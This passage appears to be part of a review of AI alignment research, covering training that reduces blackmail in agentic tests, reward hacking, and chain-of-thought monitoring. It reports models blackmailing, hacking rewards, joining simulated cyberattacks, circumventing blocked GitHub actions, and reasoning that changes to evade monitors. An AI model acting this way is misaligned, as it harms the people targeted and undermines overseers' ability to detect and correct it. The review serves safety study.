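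Other training did carry over to unfamiliar tests. One set of chats showed an assistant giving careful advice to a user who faced an ethical dilemma. About 3 million tokens of these chats worked as well on the agentic dilemmas as 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the test, and the model trained on them also did best on the broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since misbehavior was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

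In another experiment, documents about those principles, combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. All of this material described or illustrated what the model should do and why, rather than rewarding it for the absence of unwanted behavior, so its success comes closer to supporting DRA.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused the model, turned the failures into new tests, and reported that improvement on them led to safer behavior in actual use. It also added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, so the training may explain only part of the safer behavior.

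A model that looks clean on standard tests can still be dangerous. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* describes an Anthropic model that had learned to hack rewards. It took part in every simulated version of several recent cyberattacks by AI systems, while a version without the reward hacking took part in none. Ordinary tests of its behavior gave little sign of the problem.

Blocking one unwanted action can also lead to another. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by a research institute that warns about dangers from AI, mentions a case in which Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The AI agents tried to get around the block with other commands. The warning about DRO describes this kind of substitution, but the agents were still trying to reach the same goal, which is enough to explain the new commands without a reward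 that happened to coincide with them.

### What the graders see

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Graders could penalize bad intentions in this reasoning as well as bad answers. According to Cundy and Gleave, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that when developers penalize reasoning for revealing misbehavior, it can change so that it no longer alerts a monitor.

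*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the main reason for not rewarding a model's reasoning directly. Without such rewards, the reasoning may still reveal an intention to misbehave that the model has learned, through other rewards, to keep out of its answers. This gives developers a second way to detect misbehavior, one that training has not pushed the model to evade. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought.

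Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's disclosure that graders had mistakenly seen its recent models' reasoning during some of their training. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake had not made the reasoning harder to monitor, and Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, mostly agreed with the analysis.

Rewarding only the answers could still affect the reasoning, since the same parameters produce both. So far the effect seems limited. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the largest current scales did not appear to make misbehavior much harder to spot in the reasoning. OpenAI is relying more heavily on checking reasoning for misbehavior. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, its *Pacing model development in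 an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger monitoring throughout training.

Anthropic plans to review a representative sample of its training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the principles it has published for Claude. Such a review might catch a rule that rewards evasion, because a reviewer can see the problem by reading the rule and some of the answers it rewards. A blind spot in a detector would be harder to find this way, because the rewards would look correct to any reviewer who had the same blind spot.

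Azarbal and colleagues' experiment shows a drawback of hiding the reasoning from graders. A grader that sees only the finished program can't avoid rewarding thoughts about special-casing when they end in honest code. Azarbal acknowledged the dilemma, since the obvious remedy would be to train against a monitor that reads the reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues' method partly avoids the problem. They turned off the model's private reasoning when they made their training transcripts and put the reasons for good behavior in the answer, where a grader can judge them without evaluating the chain of thought.
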